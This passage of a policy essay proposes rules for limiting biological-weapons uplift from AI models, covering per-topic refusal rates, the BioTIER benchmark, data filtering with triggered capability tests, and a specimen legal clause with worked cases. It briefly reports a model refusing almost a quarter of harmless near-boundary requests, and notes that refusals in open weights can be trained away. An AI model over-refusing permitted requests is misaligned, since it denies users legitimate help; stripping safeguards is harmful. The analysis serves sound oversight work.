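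An average refusal rate can hide a topic on which a system consistently fails. If a system that refuses 95% of requests failed at random, a user who tried ten times would get through at least once about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Marshall and colleagues found that the failures were not random. One topic, which they do not name, accounted for 42 to 45% of the wrongly answered requests in the four best models, and most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A clause should therefore set a minimum refusal rate for each topic as well as an overall rate.

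BioTIER doesn't grade the accuracy of the answers, so a useless answer counts the same as an expert one. Each attempt is also a single message with no follow-up, and SecureBio hasn't yet added tests of the tricks people use to get past safeguards. Strictness also leads models to refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of them, mostly those close to the boundary, while most models answered more than 98%.

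Refusal rules fail for open weights because the developer no longer controls the system. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in its improved second run came from a filter on Google's servers that had produced none in the first. Someone running downloaded weights has no such filter and can train away any refusals built into the model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. It concludes that even the best safeguards give little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

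### Filtering first, then testing on a warning sign

Filtering can protect an open-weight model, because knowledge missing from the weights stays missing until someone trains it back in. A combined rule would require the developer to filter its training data and keep a record of what it removed. The rule would require a full capability test only after a warning sign, such as a high score on a short exam, an audit showing that the filter missed many documents, or a serious incident.

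Parts of this combined rule already exist. The EU Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life, defined by factors such as time, training computation or user access. A worrying result leads to a deeper assessment. But the Code still requires a full assessment before a model first goes on sale, so it saves less measurement than the combined rule would. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also identifies highly capable models first and applies its requirements only to those.

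The number of full tests avoided depends on how well the short exam separates dangerous models from harmless ones. In the invented example used earlier, 20 of 100 models are dangerous. The exam would send 66 models to a full test (18 dangerous and 48 harmless) and exempt 34, of which 2 would be dangerous. If filtering reduced the share of harmless models with high scores from 60% to 20%, only 34 models would need the full test. The rule would avoid almost no full tests for today's leading models, because they all beat the experts.

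The short exam must also let the model reason at length and use a search tool. Otherwise a filtered model might fail when answering from memory but work out the answers once a user gave it some papers.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines several of these choices. It is made up for illustration, and "the agency" is a government testing body.

> 1. No developer shall publish the weights of a model if the share of novices who complete the designated task is at least twice as high with the model as with only the baseline tools. A developer may host such a model only if its safeguards refuse at least 95% of the agency's restricted requests, including disguised ones.
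> 2. A novice is an adult who has passed a university biology course and has at most two weeks of laboratory experience.
> 3. The designated task is a harmless laboratory exercise that about one novice in four completes with the baseline tools.
> 4. The baseline tools are web search without AI answers and the downloadable models that the agency archived on 1 January 2027.
> 5. The developer shall record what it filtered from the training data. It must fund a trial only if the model, using a search tool, scores above the expert average on the agency's private exam, or if an audit finds that the filter failed.
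> 6. Evaluators may use any harness on the agency's list and up to 50 million tokens per exam question or trial participant.
> 7. The developer shall give evaluators a version without safeguards for at least 20 business days before the trial and let them fine-tune it on published material. Trial participants shall use the most capable version that results.
> 8. To publish the weights after a trial, the developer must show with 90% confidence that the model is below the limit in paragraph 1. To host the model without the safeguards in that paragraph, it must show only that this is more likely than not.

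The trial leaves out the safeguards because a harmless exercise cannot test them. A good filter would let the exercise through, so the clause requires a separate check of refusals, using dangerous requests. The 20 days come from the EU Code, which describes at least 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Choice | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Actor: novices | Ignores help to trained scientists, who may benefit more |
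| Task: an exercise that one in four can complete | May not predict success with a weapon, and leaves out planning and getting materials |
| Baseline: tools archived on a fixed date | Accepts the uplift those tools already give, and becomes less realistic every year |
| Effect size: doubling | Allows a rise from 25% to 49% |
| Elicitation: listed harnesses and a token limit | Misses abilities that need a better harness or a larger budget |
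| Access: an unfiltered version and fine-tuning | Delays release by about a month and adds a place from which the model could leak |
| Burden: on the developer, and heavier for open weights | Blocks some harmless open-weight models and lets some dangerous hosted ones through |
| Safeguards: 95% refusals | Still allows some dangerous answers, and will probably block some legitimate research |

The archive is meant to make the baseline reproducible. A company can withdraw a hosted chatbot, but the agency can store downloadable weights and give the same models to the control group years later.

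The easier task keeps the trial manageable, at about 55 people in each group. The heavier burden for open weights is still hard to meet with so few people, because the developer would have to measure an uplift of no more than about 1.35 to show with 90% confidence that the true uplift was below 2.

### Three models under the clause

Suppose a developer filters every document on a government list out of a model's training data, and an audit finds complete records and no problems. With a search tool, the model still works out much of what the filter removed and beats the experts on the private exam. In the trial, 55% of novices succeed with the model and 25% with the baseline tools, a ratio of 2.2. The developer therefore may not publish the weights and may host the model only with the required safeguards. Nobody has to establish where the knowledge came from. If the model could derive the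 answers only with 200 million tokens per question, the exam would not detect that ability, and there would be no trial unless another warning sign appeared.

A fixed archive date can block an open-weight model that is only slightly better than its rivals. For example, if foreign developers, whom the law does not reach, have published models since that date, 45% of novices might succeed with the best of them and 51% with a new domestic model. The new model's rate is 1.13 times that of the best rival, but 2.04 times the 25% rate for the archived tools. The clause uses the archived tools as its baseline, so the developer may not publish. The law then keeps the domestic model from researchers to prevent a rise of 6 percentage points over what anyone can already download. If the agency moved the archive date forward to include the rivals, the model would probably pass, but so might a long series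 of small improvements after it. I would keep the fixed date for a weapons rule and let the legislature change it by open vote, though the case for this weakens as more capable foreign models appear.

The last model's trial is inconclusive. It has the same result as Active Site's pooled estimate, an uplift of 1.42 with a 14% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. The developer may host the model without the extra safeguards, because compliance is much more likely than not, but it cannot publish the weights, because that requires 90% confidence and the trial gives only 86%. To reach 90%, the developer could run a larger trial. About 225 participants would be enough if the estimate stayed at 1.42, compared with Active Site's 153, but about 530 would be needed if it rose to 1.6.
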